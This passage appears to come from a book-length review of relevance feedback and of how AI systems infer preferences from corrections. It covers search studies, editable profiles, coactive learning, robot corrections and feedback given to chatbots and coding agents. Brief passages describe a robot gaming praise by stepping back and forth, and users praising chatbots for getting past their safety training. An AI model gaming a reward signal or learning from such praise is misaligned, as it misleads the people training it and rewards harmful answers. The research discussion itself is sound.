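People found a larger share of relevant articles with feedback than without it in the top 5, 10, 30 and 100 results. The group that could edit the list did significantly better than the group with no feedback, and the other two groups came in between. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, put the benefit of seeing and changing the words at 15%. However, the significant difference in precision reported in the textbook is between editing and no feedback, so the stronger evidence for editing over hidden expansion is the number of cycles, which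 was significantly lower.

Search times hardly differed between the groups, even though people using the editable version went through fewer cycles. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, a cycle took about 3.4 minutes in the editable version and 2.6 in the hidden one. People presumably spent some of the extra time reading and editing the list, but they didn't seem to resent it. All of them preferred feedback to the baseline, and several said they liked the "lazy" approach of picking suggested words instead of thinking up their own.

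The group that saw the words afterwards needed the most cycles, perhaps because people who noticed an unwanted word had to run another search to remove it. The difference from the hidden version is only about one cycle, so it may not mean much, but it suggests that showing an inference is of little use unless people can easily change it.

The result may well not apply to ordinary searching, because the task was to write a good standing query, one that would keep picking out relevant articles as new ones arrived. Koenemann's earlier study of ten experienced searchers set the same kind of task. These participants had to check every word of the query because they were there to produce one, whereas the owner of the wet house wants an article and will never look at the query again.

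The participants also marked 11 to 14 articles on average, far more than most people do. A word that recurs in a dozen relevant articles is a safer suggestion than one from a single article, so the participants probably had better lists to edit. In the Okapi library catalogue, people often marked only one book before asking for more, although the system worked best with several. *Modern Information Retrieval* gives this as one possible reason why a later Okapi study found little success with picking terms.

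Because of this result, the Rutgers group built its next systems around suggested words, but it changed the task to collecting different instances of a topic. People used the suggestions less than the researchers had expected and didn't find them very useful. *Iterative exploration, design and evaluation of support for query reformulation* describes most studies of feedback with real users as inconclusive or negative, with Koenemann's as the notable exception.

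### The effort of checking an inference

Beaulieu and Jones discussed the drawbacks of this kind of control in 1998, drawing on their work with Okapi. They treated three design questions as connected, so that a designer can't settle one without affecting the others: how much of the system's working users can see, how much mental effort the interface requires, and how the user and the system share control. A list of twenty weighted words shows users what the system has inferred and lets them change it, but it also gives them twenty decisions to make before they see another article.

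In 2002 Ruthven tried an interface that explained each change the system made to the query. Such an explanation might show that *Devon* is on the list only because both marked articles mention it. But the owner could know where a word came from and still not know how it will affect the results, which was the difficulty in choosing between *moisture* and *lime*.

Ahn and colleagues report a similar problem in White and Marchionini's experiment with suggestions that appear while people type. The suggestions were most useful early in exploratory searches, when people were least sure what they needed. But they could also misdirect those searches, because people didn't know enough to foresee how choosing a word would affect them.

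### When people edit a profile of their interests

One remedy is to let people see the effect of each edit immediately. Ahn and colleagues built this into YourNews, a news site that recommends articles based on what a person has read. The system represents the person's interests in each subject area as up to 100 weighted words, displayed in type sized by weight. People can click a word to remove it, click again to restore it, and add their own words. The system updates the recommendations right away after every change.

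Ten graduate students used YourNews to collect material for reports on two topics, school security and food contamination. Each student had the editable profile for one topic and a hidden profile for the other. They worked on each topic in two 15-minute sessions, the second with newer articles.

| | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of the items in the reports | 87% | 75% |
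| Events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |
| Events covered, food contamination | 75% | 60% |

The system's own recommendations were also significantly worse with the editable profile. One student working on school security removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of their top twenty recommendations were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for the two students who changed nothing on that topic. Removing words seemed to do more harm than adding them.

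With five students on each topic, one person can produce most of such a pattern, and people whose recommendations are already poor have more reason to edit. Still, the average result is the opposite of Koenemann and Belkin's. An earlier study that Ahn and colleagues cite found that people's edits improved incomplete or bad profiles but typically harmed good ones. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also advise caution in *NewsMe*, their study of another news system with an editable profile.

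Simple arithmetic explains the earlier study's finding. Suppose someone reviews 100 inferred words and misjudges 20% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If half of the words are bad, editing reduces the errors from 50 to 20. If only ten are bad, the person removes eight of them but also deletes 18 good ones, so the errors rise from 10 to 20. Editing helps only when the person makes fewer mistakes about the words than the system did.

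Some of the students may also have removed words to avoid articles that repeated what they already knew. In the second session they wanted new information, and many complained that redundant articles kept appearing at the top. But the system treats deleting *spinach* as a loss of interest in spinach, so the deletion doesn't bring up new articles about contaminated spinach. The same confusion between "not relevant" and "already known" arose with the Rutgers group's bad terms. Here the students could see the profile but still had no way to indicate that they already knew something.

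Newer systems can write the profile in sentences, which are easier to understand than a cloud of words. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, tested such a profile on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A language model summarised each person's recent favourites, long-term likes and long-term dislikes, and the person could edit the summaries. Over eight weeks, 216 of the 1,775 active users (12%) edited theirs at least once.

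People kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about their long-term likes, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about their dislikes. One person's summary stated that they disliked films with strong female characters such as Sarah Michelle Gellar. They replaced the sentence with "Reality TV is garbage".

The system made these mistakes even though it summarised its data well. Three researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the groups of film tags behind them and found that 98% were accurate. The system had correctly described what the low-rated films had in common, but this wasn't why people had rated them low. One user said they often watched films with other people and rated them afterwards, so some of the ratings had little to do with their own taste. Showing people the summaries can reveal such errors, which the system could not have found by checking the summaries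 against its own data.

MovieLens didn't use the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have improved anyone's recommendations. Sun and colleagues report that people who edited once later viewed 226% more films than people who didn't edit, after adjusting for activity in the previous eight weeks. But people chose whether to edit, and someone about to spend a lot of time on a film site is more likely to try its new features.

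### Showing examples instead of words

People who can't tell whether *lime* is a good word may still recognise that a set of results is wrong. CueFlik, an image search system that Fogarty and colleagues introduced in 2008, showed people what it had inferred through its search results. A person taught it a visual idea, such as "product photos" or "pictures with quiet scenery", by giving examples of images that did and didn't fit. The system measured similarity in several ways, based on colour, brightness, edges and shape. It weighted these measures to make images within each group similar and the two groups as different as possible, then used the weights to reorder the results.

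*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) summarises three experiments on what an interactive learning system should show its users. The first compared a ranked list of every image with a display of only the best and worst matches. People who saw only the best and worst matches taught the system significantly better, in less time and with fewer examples. The researchers think this display led people to ask whether the system was mostly right. The full list drew their attention to doubtful images in the middle, and correcting those may have taught the system irrelevant details.

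They also tried adding the images whose labels should, in theory, have been most informative to the system, but this made no significant difference. A question that is ideal for the algorithm may not be a good one for a person, who also needs to understand what the system has learned so far.

The drawback of the best and worst matches is that they closely resemble examples the person has already given. In the second experiment, the system chose images that showed the range of what it would accept and reject. People then gave better examples and trained significantly better filters. They reached their best result as quickly as before and with fewer examples, and spent longer overall only because they kept going afterward.

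In every version, people kept correcting the system after it had stopped improving, and their final filter was worse than the best one they had made. One participant said that the system would start out "doing really well" and then get worse. The third experiment therefore gave people a history of their earlier filters, with a graph of each one's estimated reliability, and ways to undo changes or return to an earlier filter.

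The history display took up more of people's time without improving their results. Some people treated the graph as a score, and one admitted, "I wanted the graph to go up". The ability to go back was more useful. People used it in 68% of the tasks where it was available, and one participant compared working without it to typing on a keyboard with no backspace key. With it, people also made better final filters in the same amount of time, an improvement that Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) attribute to difficult concepts in particular.

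SciNet, which Glowacka, Ruotsalo and colleagues described in papers from 2013 to 2015, estimated what a person was looking for and displayed the estimate as keywords on a circular map, with those it rated most relevant nearest the centre. People could correct the estimate by dragging a keyword inwards or outwards. *TopicSifter* (2019), which calls this type of display IntentRadar, extends the idea to feedback on whole groups of documents.

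Dragging a word is more precise than ticking it. The owner could move *ventilation* halfway out to show that it matters less than plaster, instead of keeping or deleting it. They could also correct the system without first finding an article to mark. But a map doesn't help with unfamiliar words, since someone who doesn't know what *render* has to do with damp won't know where to put it any more than whether to tick it. It would help more to show a few articles that would rise or fall as the word moved, as CueFlik did with images.

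### What feedback does to trust

People who can correct a system may become more willing to rely on it, which is useful only if the system is reliable. Ahn and colleagues state in their abstract that the editable profile produced more trust, but in their questionnaire, average confidence in the system's ability to find useful information was 3.75 out of 5 with both versions. The students' rating of how useful it was to add words fell significantly between the two sessions, from 4.1 to 2.9. Many had expected their edits to have more effect.

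Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, used deception to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better system. Their systems never learned anything and were right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, but many participants believed their corrections were improving the system between rounds.

In the first experiment, a system drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some people only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. In the other two, a system decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that had most influenced it. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the decision, and some also chose better words.

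| Experiment | People | Effect of more detailed feedback | How accuracy seemed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 107 | People thought the system had declined more | It got worse |
| Textbook passages | 144 | None found | It got better |
| Textbook passages, order varied | 94 | None found | It got better |

According to the abstract, feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objective answer. The first experiment, with 107 people, only partly supports this. Those who redrew the boxes perceived a greater decline in the system than the others did, but their accuracy estimates and trust ratings were not significantly lower. The same researchers found both effects in an earlier version of the study, in 2020. Their explanation is that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember. Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

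The textbook experiments are closer to relevance feedback, because people can reasonably disagree about which words matter. The danger there was the opposite, because people saw improvement where there was none. Giving feedback can't have caused this, because people who gave none also saw improvement, and nobody had told them the system would change. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. That is plausible, but every participant saw the highlighted words, so the experiments can't show whether the words were responsible.

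The researchers attribute the difference between faces and passages to how subjective the feedback was, but the tasks differed in other ways too. A box around a face is part of the answer, while a highlighted word is a reason for it. Participants also had to give feedback, whereas users of most real systems can ignore the request.

Control can also make people more accepting of results that haven't changed. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Parra and Brusilovsky in which people who could adjust the weights in a system that recommends academic papers judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. People may therefore say they like an editable profile even when the results are no better, or are worse. It is safer for designers to measure the results separately and check whether people's confidence rises and falls with the system's accuracy.

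### When to ask before acting

Koenemann and Belkin's editable version let people approve the new words before they took effect, whereas YourNews and CueFlik acted first and let people make changes afterwards. The better choice depends mainly on how long a mistake would last and whether anyone would notice it.

Suppose one inferred word in five is wrong, a wrong word wastes 20 seconds, and checking a word takes 5 seconds. In a single search, skipping the check wastes an average of 4 seconds per word, so asking the user isn't worth it. But if the user sets up a weekly alert for new articles and never revisits it, a wrong word wastes 20 seconds every week. Over a year, the average loss is about three and a half minutes per word, so the check is worthwhile. Rules that a coding agent stores after a correction raise the same issue because they also affect later tasks.

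Asking helps only if the person can answer well. The owner knows whether they intend to do the repairs themselves and can easily reject *Devon*, but is a poor judge of *moisture* as a search term. When a system needs approval for a word like that, it would do better to show two or three articles the change would add and two or three it would remove.

A system should get the user's approval more often for inferences about what to exclude than for inferences about what to include, because a wrong exclusion can hide good pages without the user noticing. The MovieLens summaries suggest that inferred dislikes are also more likely to be wrong than inferred likes.

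A system that asks for approval also has to decide what to do when the user doesn't answer. Sun and colleagues describe the 1,559 people who left their summaries unchanged as having read and reflected on them, but that group also includes anyone who never opened the page. If the system counts silence as consent, most of its inferences will take effect unchecked. It should wait for explicit approval before making a lasting change, and meanwhile apply the inference only to the current search, where the user can see its effect and undo it.

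## Ways to infer preferences from a correction of an AI system

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and it changes 30 files and renames a function along the way. The person replies "no". They may want the agent never to rename functions, want smaller edits, or object only to this one change. In a search system, misreading a correction spoils the next page of results, but a coding agent may go on to apply the wrong rule to every later task.

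Researchers usually represent what the person wants as a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour by how much the person would want it. The system can't observe this formula, so it has to estimate it from corrections, which requires an assumption about what leads people to make them.

### A correction as a small improvement

One of the weakest assumptions, which grew out of web search, is that the person returns something slightly better than what they were shown (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012, *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*). If someone clicks on the second and fourth results, for example, the system infers that they would have preferred a list with those two at the top. The system can learn from this preference even though that list is probably not the best possible one.

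Let $y_t$ be the system's output in round $t$, $\bar y_t$ the person's improved version, $y_t^*$ the best possible output and $U$ the value of an output to the person. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe the quality of a correction like this:

$$U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(y_t^*) - U(y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

A correction closes a share $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, of the gap to the best output. The term $\xi_t$ is the shortfall in rounds where the person's correction closes less than that or makes the output worse.

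Their basic algorithm describes each output by a list of features $\phi(y)$, gives each feature a weight, and shows the output with the highest weighted total. After a correction it changes the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(\bar y_t) - \phi(y_t)$$

This is much like Rocchio's formula, with the improved version as the wanted document and the original as the unwanted one. If the person cuts a 30-file edit down to three files, the weight on the number of files falls.

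*Regret* is the gap in value between the best output and the one the system showed. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after $T$ rounds the average regret satisfies

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\bar\xi + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the average of the shortfalls $\xi_t$, $w_*$ holds the person's true weights and $R$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. In words, the average loss is at most the average shortfall divided by $\alpha$, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Halving that second term takes four times as many rounds. If corrections close a tenth of the gap instead of half, the same guarantee takes 25 times as many. And if people keep giving misleading corrections, the shortfall term may never shrink.

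After only a few corrections, the guaranteed regret is therefore barely below the worst possible. When $R\lVert w_*\rVert = 1$, the worst possible regret is 2. If every correction closes half of the gap, the theorem guarantees an average regret of at most 1.79 after five rounds and 0.2 after 400. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general. In their worst case, each round shares no features with the earlier ones, so even a perfect correction gives no information about the next round. Rounds in real tasks do share features, so learning is probably faster.

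To check the assumption itself, they used the clicks of the 16 students in the second phase of Joachims's eye-tracking experiment. For each question, they took the student's first list of results and moved to the top everything the student had clicked on in any query for that question. By assessors' judgements, the new list was better about 60% of the time and worse about 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing, so the list hadn't changed. The inferred preferences were accurate even for the students who saw the results in reverse order.

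The same reasoning applies when someone edits a draft. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) treats the edited text as better than the draft but not as a model answer, since people fix some errors and rarely rewrite everything. The paper extends the guarantee to systems more complex than a weighted sum of features. On three standard tasks, including summarising posts, its method learned faster than the usual one, in which a person chooses between two model-written texts. An edit can show the model a better text than it would have produced. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) had already covered problems in which even an expert can make only small, local improvements.

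Coactive learning can't use a bare "no", because the person hasn't supplied a better version. If they restore the old name by hand, the system learns that the edit is better with the old name than with the new one, but not that the rest of the edit was good.

### A correction as a choice among responses

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a model that covers a bare "no" as well as an edit. They treat any response as a choice from the set of responses open to the person, and assume that people tend to choose the ones that stand for better behaviour. The probability of response $c$ is

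$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of possible responses, $r$ is the reward function, and $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that response $c$ stands for. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose responses with higher rewards. With two possible responses whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The system then updates its probabilities for different reward functions by Bayes' rule, much as PicHunter did for pictures.

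Most of the work lies in deciding what the person could have done instead:

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | Picked the other | The chosen one has the higher reward |
| Switches a robot off | Left it running | Stopping there is better than carrying on |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Pushed it some other way | The path this push implies is better than the others |
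| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Paths that avoid the rug are better on average |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | The behaviour the person expected would have been better |

The alternatives matter even when the words are clear. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The model accounts for this because "stand still" is also in $C$.

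The formula can also help a system decide what kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations of the whole task were most informative at first, and comparisons between two behaviours became more useful later.

The weakness is that the system doesn't observe the set $C$, so its designer has to guess what the person considered saying or doing. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

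### What the "no" reveals about the renamed function

Suppose the agent considers the three explanations equally likely at first. A bare "no" is equally likely under each of them, so it leaves the probabilities where they were. If the person writes "keep the old name" instead, the agent learns more. The likelihoods in this table are invented, but they are reasonable:

| Explanation | At first, and after a bare "no" | Chance of writing "keep the old name" | After "keep the old name" |
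|---|---|---|---|
| Never rename functions | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Keep edits small | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Wrong only here | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The new probabilities are the likelihoods divided by their total, 1.2, because the explanations started equal.

Whether the bare "no" is uninformative depends on what else the person might have written. The table allows for other replies, such as "change fewer files". If the only possible replies had been "no" and "keep the old name", the chance of a bare "no" would have been 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 under the three explanations. The "no" would then have lowered the probability of "never rename" to 0.11, because someone with that objection would probably have mentioned the name.

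The reply "keep the old name" makes it mostly clear what the person is complaining about, but gives little evidence of how far the rule extends. "Never rename functions" could apply to this task, to the whole project or to everything the agent does for this person. If these three versions were equally likely at first, and the person would write "keep the old name" 80% of the time under each, each ends up with a probability of 22%. The chance that the rule forbids another rename is then 67% within this task, 44% elsewhere in the project and 22% in a different project. More replies like this wouldn't help the agent choose between the versions, since the person would be equally likely to make them under all three. The agent would have to ask, or see how the person reacts to a rename somewhere else.

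The true explanation may also be missing from the list. For example, a payroll program outside the project might call the function by its old name, and the person might not mind renames that affect nothing else. They would be just as likely to write "keep the old name" as someone who never wants renames, and the agent would still give "never rename" a probability of 67%. If the agent had included this fourth explanation from the start, with the same probability as the others, it and "never rename" would each end up at 40%.

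Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in robots in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. They point out that even methods that track uncertainty fail here, because they weigh the candidates against one another without checking whether any of them is right. An agent could guard against this by reserving some probability for "none of these" and raising it when a remark, such as "Payroll calls that function", is unlikely under every candidate explanation.

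### Pushing a robot's arm

A push on a robot's arm gives more information than a "no" because it has a direction and a size. Most robots that work beside people give way when pushed and then return to their planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the push is evidence that the plan was wrong. If a robot carries a mug too high above a table and someone pushes its arm down, the robot should keep the mug low for the rest of the task.

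Their robot first works out the path that the person presumably wanted, by bending its planned path smoothly towards the push. It then compares the features of the two paths, such as height above the table, and changes its weights:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} + \eta\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the weights, $\Phi$ gives the total of each feature along a path, $\xi_H$ is the path the person wanted, $\xi_R$ is the robot's own path, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The robot then replans the task with the new weights. The weight update is essentially the one used in coactive learning, but Bajcsy and colleagues derived it by assuming that people choose pushes that approximately maximise their reward while keeping the effort small.

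Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the robot on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it low, and keeping it away from a laptop. They pushed the learning robot less than one that gave way but didn't learn, and the learning robot's paths were closer to the right one. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the right path and shown it to everyone beforehand, so the experiment didn't test people who were unsure what they wanted. The robot also had only one feature to learn about in each task besides speed.

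Pushes tend to change several features at once. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) quotes the abstract of the group's next paper, which notes that people's corrections don't isolate exactly what they want to change. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) proposes updating only the feature that the push changed most. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and a push lowers the cup by 0.3 but also brings it 0.1 closer to the person. The original rule would teach the robot both to carry cups lower and to move closer to people, while the one-feature rule would teach it only to carry them lower.

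Losey and colleagues compared the rules with a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the robot towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. With a simulated person who never made mistakes, the two rules worked equally well.

The one-feature rule fails if the biggest change is accidental, which could easily happen with the coding agent. If the person undoes the whole edit because of the renamed function, the number of files may well change the most, and the agent would conclude that they wanted a smaller edit.

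*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that these methods also interpret each push separately, although several pushes may be part of one correction.

The learned weights apply to the rest of the task. A robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised the corrected path. But Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks, which is the same difficulty as with the renamed function.

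### How people use praise and punishment

In 2015, Ho and others found that people use reward and punishment as messages to the learner. This doesn't quite fit the assumption we have made so far, that each correction is evidence about preferences that stay the same while the system learns. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite that work among the evidence that systems go wrong when they try to collect as much praise as possible. For example, if someone praises a robot for each step towards a door, it may learn to step back and forth to earn more praise. It would do better to interpret the praise as a comment that the step was good.

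MacGlashan and colleagues then showed that the message depends on how the learner has been behaving. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Each person first learned that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round every dog took the detour. This is how people rated its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

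| How the dog had behaved before | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step in a dog that had improved and punished the same step in the others. A system that recorded each rating as a fixed value of the step would have learned from some trainers that the step was good and from others that it was bad.

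The researchers propose that feedback follows the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner would normally do:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaving as usual, and $V(s)$ is the value of behaving as usual from the start. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, explains why people praised the bad dog and punished the good one. It doesn't explain why they punished the alright dog about as much as the good one, since the alright dog did what it had always done and its step had zero advantage. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving, which would also make their feedback a message.

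MacGlashan and colleagues based their learning algorithm, COACH, on advantage. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older algorithm, TAMER, learned to predict the size of the reward, so mild praise could make it unlearn good behaviour. After many quick rewards for staying near the ball, a single reward lowered TAMER's estimate for staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. The trainer knew the algorithm well, so the demonstration doesn't show how it would work for other people.

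If people give feedback to coding agents in the same way, "good" may mean only "better than last time". Someone who has put up with several 30-file edits might praise a ten-file edit even though they want a three-file one. The agent should learn to make smaller edits without concluding that ten files is the right size.

### When people step in

The timing of an interruption is also evidence of what the person objects to. If they watch the agent work and stop it seconds after it renames the function, the rename is probably the problem. If they stop it 20 files later, the problem is more likely the size of the edit.

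In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested how much a system can learn from the timing of corrections. They used 876 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm moving objects and could interrupt and redirect it. They trained models on two kinds of comparison. For the first, they used how people corrected the robot, and assumed that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the robot's planned path. For the second, they used when people stepped in, and assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then.

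The researchers tested whether the models could identify a person's goal and predict how soon the person would step in. In preliminary comparisons, the model that assumed a steady decline was off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for a version that assumed the behaviour first improved and then got worse, and 1.18 for the model based on the corrected paths. Comparing the paths point by point worked best for identifying the goal. In the final tests, combining both kinds of information did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

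Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that how and when people correct a robot provide complementary information. Their results are better evidence for the value of timing than for combining the two, because the combined model wasn't significantly better than the timing model at either task. Every recording ended in a correction, so the models learned to predict how soon a person would step in, but not whether they would. The researchers also didn't use the results to control a robot, so we don't know whether people would need to correct it less.

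### Combining words with physical corrections

When a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves the middle of its lane and may end up closer to a puddle, so the steering alone doesn't show which of these changes the driver wanted. If the driver also says "stay away from the cones", the words identify the feature that matters, and the steering shows roughly how much to change. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that combines the two.

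A language model receives the remark, along with a description of the scene and of what the physical correction changed. It marks the features that the remark is about, estimates how much each weight should change, and gives a confidence for each estimate. For feature $i$, QuickLAP then changes the weight by

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change that the physical correction made to the feature, and $\mu_i$ is the change that the language model suggests. The uncertainty $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident. $\Lambda_i$ measures resistance to change, and is large for features that the remark isn't about.

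With $\Lambda_i = 1$ and an uncertainty of 0.1, the new weight reflects 91% of the suggested change and 9% of the physical one. With an uncertainty of 9, it reflects 10% and 90%. So "stay away from the cones" can largely override the movement of the wheel, while after a vague "be careful" the weight still depends mostly on that movement. If the remark isn't about a feature, $\Lambda_i$ might be 100, and the weight would hardly change.

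In simulated driving, a version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full system. Real people were harder to understand. Fifteen non-experts drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the system's features. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. With these participants, the full system learned the right behaviour significantly more accurately than versions that used only words or only steering, and people preferred it to both. They also found it easier to understand than the steering-only version, but not significantly easier to use.

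Although the researchers had again shown people the behaviour to teach and had chosen the features in advance, the comparison still supports asking for an explanation along with an edit. If the person restores the function's old name and explains that payroll calls it, the agent gets the exact change and a reason that limits how widely to apply it.

### What silence means

People don't correct most of what a system does. Coactive learning treats an uncorrected output as its own improved version, so the difference in features is zero and the weights stay the same. The output need not have been the best possible, but if the person accepted a poor one, the improvement they didn't make adds to the shortfall $\xi_t$ and weakens the guarantee.

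In Jeon and colleagues' model, not intervening is a choice. Someone who could switch a robot off but lets it run has shown that they prefer what it was going to do over stopping it. This preference is much weaker than approval, since a person may let an agent finish a 30-file edit because they need the bug fixed today, even though they dislike the rename it includes.

Silence may also mean that the learner no longer needs feedback. Several studies have found that people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that this is because good behaviour is no longer an improvement once the learner does it regularly, though they acknowledge that trainers may also get tired. COACH does not depend on which explanation is right, because it changes nothing when it gets no feedback.

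How much an agent can learn from a person's silence depends mostly on whether they saw what it did. Suppose that after being told to "keep the old name", the agent renames another function later in the same task, this time in a small edit, and the person says nothing. Suppose also that someone who objects to renames would speak up nine times out of ten if they saw this one, and that someone who doesn't object would always stay silent.

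| Explanation | Before | After silence, if the person checks every edit | After silence, if they check one edit in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rename functions | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Keep edits small | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Wrong only here | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

If a careful reviewer leaves even one edit uncorrected, that is enough to overturn the agent's conclusion about their preferences. It means almost nothing if the person checks only a fifth of the edits, and ten uncorrected edits in a row might only show that they have stopped checking. An agent that treats every uncorrected edit as approved would become most confident about the people who supervise it least. It would be safer to count silence as evidence only when there is some sign that the person saw the change, such as opening the file or editing nearby lines.

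## Corrections given to chat assistants and coding agents

The people who pushed robot arms and trained virtual dogs knew they were teaching, but people who use a chatbot or a coding agent mostly want to get a job done, and they correct the system in passing in their next message. Researchers can now study large collections of these messages to see how people correct a system without being asked for feedback.

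### Feedback in chatbot conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. A message counted as negative feedback if it rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something the answer had left out, such as a label on the y-axis of a chart. This is how many messages contained feedback of any kind (one LMSYS conversation dropped out because of a labelling error):

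| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The feedback rates are far higher than those for search engine feedback features such as Excite's "More Like This" link, probably because users have to ask for the changes they want anyway, such as a label on a chart axis, and each request also serves as feedback.

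The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. People who get a good answer straight away tend to leave, so something is more likely to have needed fixing in a conversation that reaches a fifth message. For both reasons, the table doesn't show that nearly every answer was bad.

Praise can be an unreliable signal. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find more feedback in LMSYS and WildChat, then compared the prompts that led to praise with randomly chosen ones. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. The researchers read them and found that people tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request. On LMSYS, many users were trying to get around the model's safety training and used praise to encourage harmful answers. On WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written on average. A system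 that learned from all praise would learn from both groups. The comparison is rough, because the language model found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had labelled by hand.

### How people correct coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so a misunderstanding can lead to wrong edits or commands as well as poor answers. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 229,000 prompts from almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with such agents.

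In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. *Pushback* covers three kinds of message:

| Type | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or redirects the work | "You changed the wrong file" |
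| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work without explaining | "Undo that" |
| Failure report | Reports that the result doesn't work | "The tests are failing" |

An agent can learn different things from corrections, rejections and failure reports. A correction usually identifies what to change, while a bare rejection is as ambiguous as a "no" on a search result. A failure report may not involve a misunderstanding, because the agent may have known exactly what the user wanted but written code that didn't work. In that case, asking the user more questions would not have prevented the failure.

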